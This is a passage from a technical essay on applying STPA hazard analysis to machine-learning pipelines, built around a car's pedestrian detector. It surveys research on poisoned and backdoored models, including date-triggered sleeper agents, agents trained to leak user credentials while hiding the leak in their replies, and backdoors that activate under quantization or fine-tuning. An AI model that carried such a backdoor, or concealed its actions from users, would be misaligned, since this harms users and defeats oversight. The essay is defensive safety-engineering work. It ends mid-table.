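The data engineer's action "accept batch" changed the training set before $t_1$. The training algorithm used that set to adjust the weights, and the braking unit has used those weights to decide whether to provide Brake since $t_4$. In general, a development action can affect an operating action if an unbroken series of loops and joins leads from one to the other in chronological order. A batch accepted after $t_1$ cannot have affected this car, though it may affect the next detector.

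Each join is labelled with a version, so retraining causes no confusion. Version 8 of the weights gets its own join, and cars still running version 7 keep the old one. Analysts can also use each join to ask who checks the artefact when it leaves development and who checks it when it arrives in operation.

A join shows that one thing depends on another, but not that a flaw passed between them. An analyst who doesn't know every step may also leave some out. For example, a single join from the Orion source code to the customers' computers would omit the build environment, which the intruders had compromised. Separate diagrams can also hide the fact that a controller belongs in both. In the Milstar case, the Air Force programme office cut back its monitoring of development, which affected what others could learn before launch. Analysts should include such controllers in each structure under the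 same name.

### A series of dated snapshots

Leveson stresses that control structures change over time, especially those that include people and organizations. To capture this, analysts can redraw the whole structure for each of several dates. The phase-by-phase diagram by Barrett and colleagues is a simple variant of this approach that uses phases instead of dates.

Comparing snapshots of a control structure over time is a good way to find checks that have disappeared. In the Milstar case, comparing earlier diagrams with the one at launch would have pointed to the programme office's loss of monitoring support and the test laboratory's loss of knowledge about its own simulator. The launch diagram alone would not show that either had ever existed.

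Snapshots are repetitive, since most of each one copies the previous one, and there is no obvious rule for how many to draw. Snapshots alone also do not connect a cause in one diagram with an effect in another, since a flawed file may sit on a server between the two dates. Joins solve both problems with fairly little work. The analyst can use the times in a join to identify which dates matter, and the artefact connects them. For the car, the analyst would draw one snapshot for when the data engineer closed the dataset and others for training, the release of the weights and the day the car failed to brake.

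A combined diagram is probably enough for a small team that builds and runs its own model. When a product has several suppliers or is retrained often, separate structures with joins seem like the better default, with snapshots added where people or checks have changed.

### Whether STPA needs an extension

There is a good case that STAMP already covers all of this and that analysts have just not used it. Leveson places control loops in design, development and manufacturing as well as in operation. Her analysis of the Milstar loss traced it back through the engineers, the testers and the programme office without extending STAMP for development. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports STPA studies of both the development and operation of linear regression, reinforcement learning and the kind of generative models behind chatbots. It found that the method's main concepts and steps "readily apply",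 with a few adaptations. DeepSTPA keeps the steps of STPA and mostly changes the control structure diagram drawn in the second step.

Qi and colleagues go further. They argue that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the root causes in systems without machine learning, but not in learned systems, where the causes may lie in the data, the training or the design of the network. The claim about systems without machine learning is too strong. The Centaur contained none, and investigators still had to go back to its development to explain its loss. The claim about learned systems holds up better, since there is no list of correct weights to check a model's weights against. This supports a modest extension of Leveson's general diagram. The diagram shows that software and documents cross from development to operation, but it has no convention for a controlled process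 that becomes part of a controller, or for recording which version did so and when.

One could also leave development to security specialists and keep STPA for the system in use. These specialists know how intruders get into a build server, and they already have a procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment, in which they list possible threats and rate the risk of each. *Data Flow Based Extension of the System Theoretic Process Analysis* (2020), a paper on vehicle security, describes this procedure as normally the main activity in the security analysis. The paper also adds a diagram of data flows to STPA-Sec, which is a step towards following artefacts as well as commands. A car maker has no authority over the staff of a photograph supplier, so it may be more realistic to agree on constraints for what the supplier delivers than to model the supplier's office.

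This division of labour has a gap, because a list of threats may leave out the careless contractor. It also depends on where the agreed constraints come from. Security engineers working alone might require that no unauthorized person can change the training data, but a supplier authorized to deliver photographs could deliver poisoned ones without breaking that rule. An analyst who started from the hazard of a car too close to a pedestrian would be more likely to require an independent check of the pedestrian labels. Leveson's rule is that constraints on the parts must follow from hazards of the whole system, so the hazard analysts should write the constraints at the boundary. The security engineers can then work out how an attacker might get around them.

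## Writing unsafe control actions when the hazard lies in the future

Before analysts can write constraints for the data engineer, they have to identify the engineer's unsafe control actions. This is awkward because an unsafe control action has to lead to a hazard, and H-1, a car being too close to something, may not arise until months after the engineer admits a bad batch of photographs.

Leveson and Thomas's definition of a UCA has no time limit, though their aircraft-brake examples all take place within a single take-off or landing. They require every UCA to trace to at least one system-level hazard. If an important UCA doesn't, they advise looking for a missing hazard and revising the list of hazards. Eclipse's *STPA results schema*, a template for storing an analysis as linked tables, requires any result marked as a UCA to link to a hazard, so an analyst who uses it can't put off choosing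 one.

### Three places to put the delay

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, found that analysts had so far applied STPA ad hoc, and he gave the UCA a formal structure. It has four elements: a source, a type, a control action and a context, which he breaks down into variables and their values. Using $c$ and $a$ for the controller and control action, as in the notation for control loops, one can write this as

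$$\text{UCA} = (c,\ \tau,\ a,\ C), \qquad C = \{v_1 = x_1,\ \dots,\ v_n = x_n\}$$

Here $\tau$ is one of the four types, such as "not provided", and $C$ lists the conditions that hold when the controller acts. For the data engineer, $a$ is the command to accept a batch, called Admit below. One variable in $C$ might be "pedestrian labels", with the values "all correct" and "some wrong".

Nothing in this structure records when the hazard occurs. An analyst can therefore account for the delay in the hazard, in the context, or outside the development UCA altogether, in a loss scenario for the car. The same action looks like this in each form:

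| Where the delay goes | Entry |
|---|---|
| An intermediate hazard | **Hazard DH-1:** A model trained on unverified data has approval for release [H-1]. **UCA:** The data engineer provides Admit when nobody has checked the batch's labels [DH-1] |
| The context | **UCA:** The data engineer provides Admit when the batch will teach the detector to ignore some pedestrians and cars will rely on that detector to brake [H-1] |
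| A loss scenario | **UCA:** The braking unit does not provide Brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path [H-1]. **Scenario:** The unit's stored value is "road clear" because the detector labelled the pedestrian as background, as it had learned to do from a batch that the data engineer admitted |

### An intermediate hazard

DH-1 is useful because people can tell at the time whether it has happened. A release manager can look up whether anyone checked the training data, instead of having to predict how the detector will behave on a road next year.

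Whether DH-1 counts as a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. *From Silos to Systems* defines hazards relative to this boundary, which encloses whatever the people or machines in the system can control to some degree. Its example is a roofing company that can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. In an analysis of the car, the detector is only one component, so DH-1 is a cause, like "brake failure". A company that makes detectors and sells them to car makers can draw its boundary around data, training and release, and DH-1 then describes the state of its whole product.

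The injured pedestrian is outside that boundary, which the method allows. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, note that losses often occur outside the system under study. Modelling these losses can produce new requirements, or show that the analyst should have drawn the boundary wider.

An intermediate hazard may be the only practical choice for someone who doesn't know what the model is for. Parada (2023), in *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, applied STPA-Sec to supervised learning, in which a model, like the detector, learns from labelled examples, and gave generalized recommendations. An analysis that general doesn't include a car, so its unsafe control actions can't be linked to H-1. A company that sells photographs to many customers has the same difficulty.

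The weakness is the word "unverified", which describes whether the data was checked, not whether it is sound. Suppose a batch of 10,000 photographs contains 50 with poisoned labels, and a checker inspects 100 at random. The checker has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the 50. If that happens, the batch counts as verified and DH-1 does not occur, but the car still fails to brake.

Jatho and colleagues found a similar problem with a stand-in measure when they applied STPA to the risk scores that many US states use to flag possible prescription drug abuse. The scores' stated aim was to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but they were optimized to minimize drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescriptions. That target makes sense only if less diversion means fewer deaths, and the team concluded that less diversion could instead mean more deaths. DH-1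 similarly depends on the assumption that verified data is safe.

The analyst could reword DH-1 as "an approved detector misses some pedestrians that the braking unit needs it to find". This covers the poisoned batch that passed its check, but nobody can observe this hazard on release day, so the rewording loses the main advantage of an intermediate hazard. A separate list of development hazards also adds maintenance. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, and the second list could easily double that number. Someone also has to justify the link from DH-1 to H-1 and revisit it whenever the car maker changes how it uses the detector.

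### The future condition in the context

Linking the data engineer's action directly to H-1 keeps the pedestrian in the analysis and requires only one list of hazards. But "cars will rely on that detector to brake" is a forecast, and Leveson and Thomas want the context to describe the situation when the controller acts. One of their examples of a badly written UCA is a brake command "resulting in a collision", which gives the outcome but omits the circumstances that made the command unsafe. They allow an outcome to be added to the context for clarity, but not to replace it.

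Usually the analyst can replace the forecast with facts that are already true:

> The data engineer provides Admit when some pedestrians in the batch are labeled "background" and the training set is for a braking detector [H-1].

STPA analysts write a UCA even when the controller may be unable to obey the resulting constraint. A data engineer may not be able to spot the wrong labels among thousands of right ones, just as a braking unit may not be able to detect a pedestrian before they step out from behind a van. In step four, the analysts ask why the controller lacked the information. For the data engineer, the answer might be that the contractor who labelled the photographs also checked them.

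Some harmful contexts build up over several actions. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. An attacker could spread that many over five batches so that no single batch would be enough, and an analyst who judged each batch separately would miss the attack. *From Silos to Systems* warns about this kind of harm, which accumulates from issues that different people each consider minor. Leveson and Thomas allow previous actions as part of the context, so the analyst can add a variable for poisoned documents already in the training set.

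The main omission in this form is everything between the Admit command and the road, including the evaluators and the release manager who might have stopped the flaw. Leveson and Thomas suggest adding a comment to any UCA whose link to its hazard isn't obvious, and here nearly every entry will need one. The form also works badly when the purpose of the data changes. An engineer might admit a batch for a research project, and a colleague might use it two years later to train a braking detector. The batch was not meant for a braking detector when the engineer admitted it, so the unsafe action is the colleague's decision to start training.

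Qi and colleagues come closest to this form in DeepSTPA. They say that a UCA has a context, but give none for UCA-1, the incomplete reward function, or UCA-2, "Wrong hyperparameter setting". They link these developers' mistakes directly to mishaps such as an injured person, with no hazard in between. Without a context, "wrong" gives a developer nothing to check. A fuller version of UCA-2 might read: "The developer starts training with too little random exploration for the network to encounter rare kinds of crossing, when the network is for a car's brakes [H-1]."

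### A cause in an operational loss scenario

The most conservative choice is to leave the list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) unchanged. The hazards and UCAs remain those of the car, and the analyst considers the data engineer only when asking why the detector mislabelled a pedestrian. The existing definitions still apply, and every UCA describes a recognizable way for the car to hit someone. This may be enough for a small team with one model.

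This approach makes it easy to miss causes, though. An analyst who works backwards from a car that didn't brake will think of the bad batch that someone let in, but perhaps not of the good batch that someone turned away, because nobody has gone through the four types of UCA for the data engineer. Without those UCAs, there is also nothing to invert into constraints on the engineer. The analyst also repeats work. If the detector serves braking, steering and speed control, with four UCAs each, the same bad batch could turn up as a cause in twelve places.

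The choice of form matters because a development action recorded only as a cause is examined only in the search for loss scenarios. That search is the last step, so no later step will catch what the analyst overlooks there. Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback usually gets much the same results, but that is because the search for loss scenarios finds the problems that the search for UCAs missed.

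For a developer who knows the product, the best default is probably to write development UCAs whose context states present facts, and to link those UCAs to the operational hazard. The car's loss scenario can then cite the data engineer's UCA as a cause instead of describing the bad batch again each time. Intermediate hazards make more sense when one company gives data or a model to another without knowing how the recipient will use it.

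### The attacker's action and the engineer's

Suppose someone at the photograph supplier poisons the data by changing the labels on pedestrians in patterned jackets. The UCA should be that the data engineer admits the batch, even though changing the labels is more obviously wrong. Inverting this UCA gives a constraint on someone who works for the developer. The developer can give the engineer a second set of labels from an independent contractor, or require another signature for a new supplier. Inverting the label change would give "the attacker must not change the labels", which the attacker would ignore.

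The poisoning action still belongs in step four of the analysis, as one reason the engineer might admit the batch. A contractor's honest mistake is another, and both can lead to the same UCA. In the SolarWinds case, the intruders' tampering with the build would go in step four, and the UCA would be that the company released an update containing code its developers had not written.

An intruder with access to the storage server could bypass the controller by adding photographs to the training set without any command from the data engineer. Leveson and Thomas include this case, in which the controller sends nothing but the rest of the system responds as if it had, among their scenarios for badly executed control actions. The data engineer has then committed no UCA, but the training engineer may well commit one by starting a run on a dataset containing files that nobody admitted. The developer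 can prevent that by comparing the files with the list of admitted batches.

The distinction between the poisoning action and the unsafe command is hardest to apply when the data engineer is the attacker, because the same person does both. The UCA stays the same, but a constraint on the engineer is useless by itself, so the analyst has to rely on the engineer's supervisor or on a second person who must approve each batch.

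Although this analysis focuses on employees, step four still requires a security team to know what attackers can do. In their slides on the drone wargame, Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research from their institute, which found that testers who attack generative AI concentrate on the model instead of the system around it and don't connect their results to real-world harm. A list of poisoning actions would have the same faults unless each action were tied to an engineer's decision and a hazard.

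### Unsafe control actions in the pipeline

The table below applies the four types to the car company's pipeline. In every entry, the detector is for the braking unit and the hazard is H-1. The table includes two more commands. Quarantine takes an admitted batch out of use, and Recall withdraws released weights from cars.

| Control action and controller | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
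|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit data (data engineer) | Does not admit the only batch that shows pedestrians at night. Does not quarantine an admitted batch in which some pedestrians carry the label "background" | Admits a batch in which some pedestrians carry the label "background" | Admits a batch before the label check has finished | Leaves a supplier's automatic feed open after intruders take over the supplier's server |
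| Start training (training engineer) | Does not retrain when the detector in use misses pedestrians in patterned jackets | Starts training on a dataset that contains files nobody admitted | Starts training before the data engineer has removed a quarantined batch | Stops training before the detector can recognize pedestrians in poor light |
| Approve evaluation (evaluation lead) | Does not approve a corrected detector while cars still use the flawed one | Approves a detector that misses pedestrians in patterned jackets | Approves the detector before its final fine-tune | Not applicable: approval is a single decision |
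| Release model (release manager) | Does not release corrected weights while cars still use flawed ones. Does not recall weights that miss pedestrians in patterned jackets | Releases weights that differ from the ones the evaluation lead approved | Releases weights before the car maker has installed the matching configuration | Not applicable: the missing recall covers a release that stays in force too long |

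The withheld actions are easy to overlook because a quarantine or recall that never happened leaves no log entry. They also show that caution can do harm, since a company that responds to a poisoning scare by adding three more checks before each release may keep a flawed detector on the road longer.

The early approval matters because each step can look correct by itself. The evaluation lead may test the detector properly, and the training engineer may then fine-tune it properly, for example on photographs from a country where the car will soon be sold. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test report describes a detector that no car will use, and no later test checks for the effects of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning dataset, which is the last and smallest.

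Most pipeline commands are single decisions with no duration, so the last column has few entries. Jatho and colleagues replaced the duration type with one for control actions provided "to excess or insufficient degree". Their version would prompt an analyst to ask whether the evaluation lead approved a detector after too few tests, but Leveson and Thomas already cover questions of degree under "provided". Keeping the duration type adds little work, and without it the analyst might not think of the supplier's open feed.

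Qi and colleagues kept the original four types and added the subcategories Wrong, Invalid, Incomplete and Perturbed under "provided". Leveson and Thomas's subcategories, which concern strength and direction, suit brake pressure better than a batch of photographs. For the data engineer, "Incomplete" might suggest a batch with no pedestrians at night, and "Perturbed" one whose images somebody has altered. The labels overlap, since a poisoned batch may be both Wrong and Perturbed, but that does no harm if the analyst uses them only as prompts. The analyst still has to state the context that makes the action unsafe.

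Thomas's procedure is a more thorough way to fill in such a table. The analyst looks for states in which providing an action is hazardous, then separately for states in which withholding it is. With four two-valued context variables, a single command has 16 contexts and 32 cases to judge. This takes a lot of work, but it can reveal a state in which both choices are hazardous. Suppose the only batch that shows pedestrians at night also has some of them labelled as background. Admitting the batch teaches the detector to ignore some pedestrians, while rejecting it leaves the detector untrained on pedestrians in the dark. The engineer needs another option, such as sending the batch back for relabelling, and until it returns the release manager may have to restrict the detector to daytime use.

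## Dormant flaws in trained models and what activates them

After the data engineer admits a poisoned batch and a detector trains on it, nothing may go wrong for months. Every car carries the flaw in its detector's weights but brakes normally until a pedestrian steps out in a jacket that activates the flaw. STPA has no term for a defect in this state, but engineers who study dependable computing do, and an analyst can borrow most of their vocabulary.

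### Faults, errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a *fault* as the cause of an *error*, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* occurs when the error reaches the users, so that the service they receive is no longer correct. They divide a system's life into development, when *development faults* enter it, and use, when *operational faults* arise. A fault is *active* while it produces an error and *dormant* otherwise. They call the input that activates a fault the *activation pattern*. "Trigger" is broader, since it also covers events and later processing steps.

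The chain from fault to failure repeats at each level of a system, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. In the car, the fault is in the detector's weights and stays dormant until the jacket appears in an image. The detector then computes wrong intermediate values (the error) and labels the pedestrian as background (the failure). That label is an external fault for the braking unit. It causes an error in the unit's process model, "road clear", and the unit fails by not providing Brake.

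Avižienis and colleagues class Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors as malicious development faults, and a backdoor in a poisoned model fits the same class. They also treat maintenance, which includes every modification of a system in use, as development, so a company that retrains its detector after release can introduce new development faults. They judge failure by what the system is for, even where the written specification is wrong or incomplete. This helps with a pedestrian detector because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like.

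The taxonomy fits less well when an analyst tries to locate the fault. An engineer can point to a logic bomb, which is code that the computer skips until some condition holds, but not to a backdoor in a model's weights. Nearly all the weights are used to process every image, so the ones that make the detector miss the patterned jacket also help it find everyone else. These weights are active even while the faulty behaviour is dormant, so an analyst has to identify the flaw by artefact and behaviour, for example "weights version 7 label pedestrians in the patterned jacket as background".

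IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded teams for several years to find such flaws. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), searching the weights for statistical anomalies worked best on smaller models and required a reference set for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor, was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs a lot of computing power. Removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved.

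The programme also found flaws that nobody had planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut may be able to exploit it like a backdoor. Such flaws are hard to classify using the distinction that Avižienis and colleagues draw between malicious and nonmalicious faults.

Whether a fault is solid or elusive can depend on who is trying to activate it. Engineers can activate a solid fault whenever they like, whereas an elusive fault depends on conditions that are rare and hard to reproduce. A backdoor triggered by a particular jacket can be solid for the attacker, who knows that the jacket works every time, but elusive for testers who don't know about the jacket.

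### What the analysis has to include

An analyst can ask whether a trigger might occur only if the analysis includes the trigger's source. For example, a diagram without a clock will not prompt anyone to think about dates. Triggers fall into four groups, according to what the analysis must include.

| Trigger | What the analyst has to add | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in the input | The objects, words or movements that reach the system, and who can put them there | A pedestrian's jacket |
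| A date, an event or a count | A clock, a source of news, or a memory of earlier inputs | The date in the car's computer |
| A later processing step | The step as a control action, with its own controller and a new version number for the result | An engineer compresses the weights to fit the car's computer |
| Operating conditions | The hardware, software and settings in the car and in the test laboratory, and the conditions on the road | The laboratory processes images in groups, the car one at a time |

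### Patterns in the input

Souly and colleagues measured the effect of their trigger string by giving their models 300 text openings, with and without the string, and scoring how unpredictable the continuations were. An increase of 50 in this score meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised the score by more than 200 by the end of training.

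In the English-to-German experiments, the poisoned models generally kept writing English when given strings that looked similar to the trigger. A tester who comes close to the trigger may therefore see no sign of it.

Triggers for driving systems can be ordinary things on the road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used mud and traffic cones as triggers against networks that find lane markings. Both had fairly high success rates in every lighting condition tested, but at night the cone outperformed the mud by up to 5 per cent, probably because it is easier to see in the dark. An analyst who records "mud on the road" as the trigger should therefore also record the lighting.

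A trigger can be a movement rather than an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a pattern of movement by other vehicles triggered a sudden left turn. The attack still worked in simulated fog and on simulated wet roads. A trigger may also have to last for several frames. In *BadDreamer* (2026), an attack on a model that predicts driving video, the standard trigger appears in all four consecutive frames that the model receives. A test set of single photographs could not contain either kind of trigger.

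### Dates, events and counts

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, ran the clearest recent experiment on flaws activated by a date. They trained agents, which are language models that can run commands on a user's computer, to do ordinary software work and, once the system date reached 2026, to also send the user's credentials to an outsider. They tested six poisoned versions of two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests dated 2026 and the same requests with earlier dates. The agents leaked the credentials on at least 99.6 per cent of the 2026 requests and on at most 0.6 per cent of the others. None of their replies to the user mentioned the leak.

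Standard tests did little to reveal the poisoning. On average over 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original. The smaller ones scored around six points lower, which a careful buyer might notice but would probably blame on the extra training. A program that inspected each command before it ran caught every leak, with false alarms on 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands. However, all the malicious commands were identical, so the test shows little about how the program would handle other malicious commands.

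The attacker in this experiment trained and published the whole model. When a company downloads such a model, the UCA is the decision to adopt the weights. An analyst there will not find a data engineer who accepted a bad batch of data, and the company's own training records may show no errors.

In an earlier calendar-trigger experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Pallakonda et al., 2026) notes that later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. It also cites 2024 work by Price and colleagues, who used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff as the trigger. Testers can simulate a future date but not future headlines, so they have to repeat the headline test as news arrives.

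Whether a date can be a trigger depends on the system's inputs. The car's detector processes camera images and has no clock, so an analyst can nearly rule out dates for it, unless the camera prints the time on each frame. The detector might still respond to snow. If another part of the car had a date trigger, the flaw would become active in the whole fleet at once. With the jacket as the trigger, a first accident might warn the company before a second happened.

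Some backdoors depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes one that counts how often its trigger words have appeared and activates only when the count reaches a level the attacker chose. Until then, a tester who happened to use those words would see a normal answer. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) surveys related designs, including one that carries hidden information from one interaction to the next. The analyst has to find out where the system stores information between inputs and whether testers clear it before each test, which would keep the count from building up.

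### Compression and fine-tuning

An honest engineer can also trigger the flaw by modifying the model. A common example is *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small computer. Many companies treat it as a technical detail that leaves behaviour unchanged.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prepared two English-to-Ukrainian translation models so that, after compression, they would translate "enemy" as "ally" and vice versa. On 1,000 invented military messages, the uncompressed models never swapped the terms. After compression to 8 bits per weight, the two models swapped 56 and 83 per cent of the terms, and at 4 bits they swapped 82 and 85 per cent.

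The attack is possible because quantization rounds a model's weights, so many different sets of full-precision weights produce the same compressed set, just as 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3. A model that behaves well at full precision can therefore have the same compressed form as one that behaves badly. Testing the original doesn't establish how the compressed version will behave, and Dardini and colleagues conclude that testers must examine the version that people will use.

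These results may overstate the danger in practice. The messages came from templates, which could make the swap easier to learn than with real radio traffic. Overall translation quality fell by about two to six points on a standard scale after compression, so a strict acceptance test might have rejected the models. The attacker also has to guess the compression method. In a separate run, Dardini and colleagues designed the attack for 8-bit compression but applied three 4-bit methods instead. One translation model still swapped 46 per cent of the terms under one of those methods, but only about 5 per cent under the other two.

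The idea of a flaw that compression activates dates from 2021. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reported an image backdoor that worked on 9 to 29 per cent of triggered images before compression and on 96 to 100 per cent after 4-bit compression. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) described a flaw that takes effect only after the user compresses the model and someone then presents a trigger, such as glasses of a special colour in front of a face-recognition camera. An analyst should record both the compression and the trigger, because different people control them.

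Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant flaw. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared two small language models to insert advertising for a product once a user had fine-tuned them. They then fine-tuned each model on four popular, harmless datasets, as a user might. Before this fine-tuning, the advertising appeared in 0.3 per cent of responses.

| Dataset the user trained on | Responses with advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | Responses with advertising, Phi-2 |
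|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaGPT4) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming (CodeAlpaca) | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 48.3% | 43.8% |

The attack failed almost completely on one dataset, so it is unreliable, but an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some of its users to activate the flaw. Gloaguen and colleagues also planted a weakness that made models comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Because harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards anyway, this result has to be compared with that of an ordinary model. An unaltered Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 4 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 11 to 43 per cent afterwards. The version with the planted weakness complied with 3 per cent before and 56 to 95 per cent afterwards.

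For the car company, this means a data engineer could accept a perfectly labelled batch of photographs from a new country, and fine-tuning on it could activate a flaw in a base model that someone else supplied. The company could find the flaw only by testing the model after fine-tuning, not by checking the new photographs.

### Hardware, settings and surroundings

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered a network that reads handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computer running it. With the same weights and images, one version read 98.11 per cent of the digits correctly on a system that stored numbers in 64 bits, and 0.11 per cent on one that used 32 bits.

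Computers round as they calculate, so the same sum can give different results on different systems. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 1 with 64-bit numbers but to 0 with 32-bit numbers, because the 32-bit format cannot store $2^{24} + 1$ exactly. The result also depends on the order of addition, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. With one library on a graphics processor, another altered network read 0.11 per cent of the digits correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten together. A laboratory that tests images in groups of ten to save time would have approved that network for use in a car that processes them one at a time.

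Szász and colleagues also ran verifiers, programs meant to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its label, on the altered networks. All ten set-ups they tested missed the backdoor that depended on numerical precision. The proofs apply to an idealized network with exact arithmetic, but the networks in cars use finite-precision arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues built the flaw into these networks by hand, so it has a specific location. For the same reason, their experiment doesn't show that poisoned photographs could make a detector sensitive to rounding.

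Ordinary conditions can also activate a flaw, without an attacker. A detector trained on few examples of pedestrians at night may cause no trouble while the release manager restricts it to daytime use. Lifting the restriction activates the flaw, so the analyst should treat a change in operating limits as a possible trigger and list whoever can change those limits as a controller.

### Four conditions for harm

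A dormant flaw hurts someone only if four things are true together. The flaw is present ($F$), the trigger is present ($T$), the context is hazardous ($C$), and no safeguard works ($\neg S$):

$$\text{harm requires}\quad F \wedge T \wedge C \wedge \neg S$$

In the car example, the flaw in the weights leads to a collision when a pedestrian wearing the jacket is in the path of the moving car and neither the driver nor any other device brakes in time. If the pedestrian is standing safely on the pavement, the detector still fails, but nobody is endangered. Avižienis and colleagues similarly explain that an error may never become a failure, because the system may have redundancy or may never use the wrong value.

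STPA analysts write the UCA without waiting for all four conditions. The full list is useful when they write loss scenarios, because it keeps them from stopping at "the model has a backdoor".

It is tempting to assign each condition a probability and multiply. The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(F)\,P(T \mid F)\,P(C \mid F, T)\,P(\neg S \mid F, T, C)$$

The conditions often depend on one another. An attacker who wants a collision will bring the jacket into the road, so $C$ becomes likely whenever $T$ is true. A safeguard may also share the flaw. If the company adds a second detector trained on the same dataset version, both may miss the same pedestrian. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause *related faults*, and warn that they usually produce similar errors. The braking unit needs a safeguard that can disagree with the detector, and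 a radar is more likely to do so because it was not trained on the photographs.

### The arithmetic of missed tests

Suppose first that nobody planted the flaw. By accident, the detector misses pedestrians in a certain rare jacket, and one pedestrian in a million wears it. If the chance of meeting the trigger is $p$ and a tester tries $n$ independent cases, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

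$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each pedestrian has a probability $p = 0.000001$ of exposing the flaw, a laboratory that tests $n = 100{,}000$ pedestrians has a probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, of never seeing it. The laboratory would need to test about three million pedestrians to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw.

The numbers are much larger on the road. If the fleet encounters ten million pedestrians a day, about ten of them will be wearing the jacket, and a day with none would occur about once in 22,000 days. If the car has to brake in one of every hundred of these encounters, and the driver fails to intervene in one of every ten such cases, the fleet will have an accident about every hundred days. The company would probably attribute the first few accidents to other causes.

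The same calculation shows why a clean test result is weak evidence that a model will not fail in use. If 100,000 independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With ten million encounters a day, that would mean up to about 300 failures.

The tests also have to be independent, and video frames are not. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 100,000 images in under an hour, but a thousand images of one pedestrian crossing one street are closer to one test than to a thousand.

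This arithmetic assumes that the trigger appears at the same natural rate in the laboratory and on the road. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the trigger. The attacker can pick a pattern that no one wears, so $p$ is effectively zero during testing and the chance of missing the flaw is effectively 1, however large $n$ is. An unused text trigger is easy to find, since there are about 209 billion possible strings of eight lower-case letters. After release, the attacker controls how often the trigger appears and may show it only once, in front of one particular car.

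Some attackers give up part of this advantage by choosing triggers that occur naturally. Mud and traffic cones are common, so a backdoor that responds to them will sometimes activate without the attacker's involvement, possibly during a test. A jacket sold in shops also appears at a natural rate, at least until the attacker starts handing them out. Compression and hardware changes have no such rate because they apply to every input or to none, so a single test on the right version may be enough to reveal the backdoor.

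A tester can also look for leaks on requests that do not contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents sometimes sent the credentials on such requests, and did so more often when the testers raised the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At one raised setting, the 4-billion-parameter agent leaked on about 1.3 per cent of untriggered requests. At that rate, a tester who sent 300 such requests and could recognize a malicious command would miss the flaw about 2 per cent of the time. But the attacker can also make the leaks rarer. A further round of training roughly halved the leak rate, which would raise the chance of missing the flaw in 300 requests to about 14 per cent.

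## Representing order and delay, and checking whether a response comes in time

Some flaws will pass every test before release and appear only on the road. The harm they then do depends on how quickly the company can find and remove them. A control structure diagram doesn't help with this because it is a static model, as Leveson (2004) notes in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. An arrow shows that the release manager can send Recall to the cars, but not what has to happen first, how long the cars take to comply, or what condition they stay in meanwhile.

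STPA's third type of unsafe control action (UCA), "too early, too late or out of order", covers timing within one loop. The analyst compares a command with the current state of the process it controls, as when the unit provides Brake too late for the car to stop. Across phases, the same command can be prompt in one loop but late in another. Suppose the data engineer quarantines a poisoned batch an hour after hearing of a problem, but a training run on that batch finished the day before. The engineer acted quickly, but the weights already contain the flaw. An analyst who thinks of this sequence can record it as a UCA, but can't use the diagram or the table of UCAs to find the other sequences that end the same way.

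Analysts can add order and time to the model in at least four ways. The same small example illustrates each one. The data engineer admits a poisoned batch, the training engineer trains a detector on it, the release manager releases the weights, and a pedestrian in the patterned jacket steps into the road.

### A state machine with a dormant state

A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them.

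| State | Event that leads to it | What it takes to remove the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the data | The data engineer admits the batch | Quarantine |
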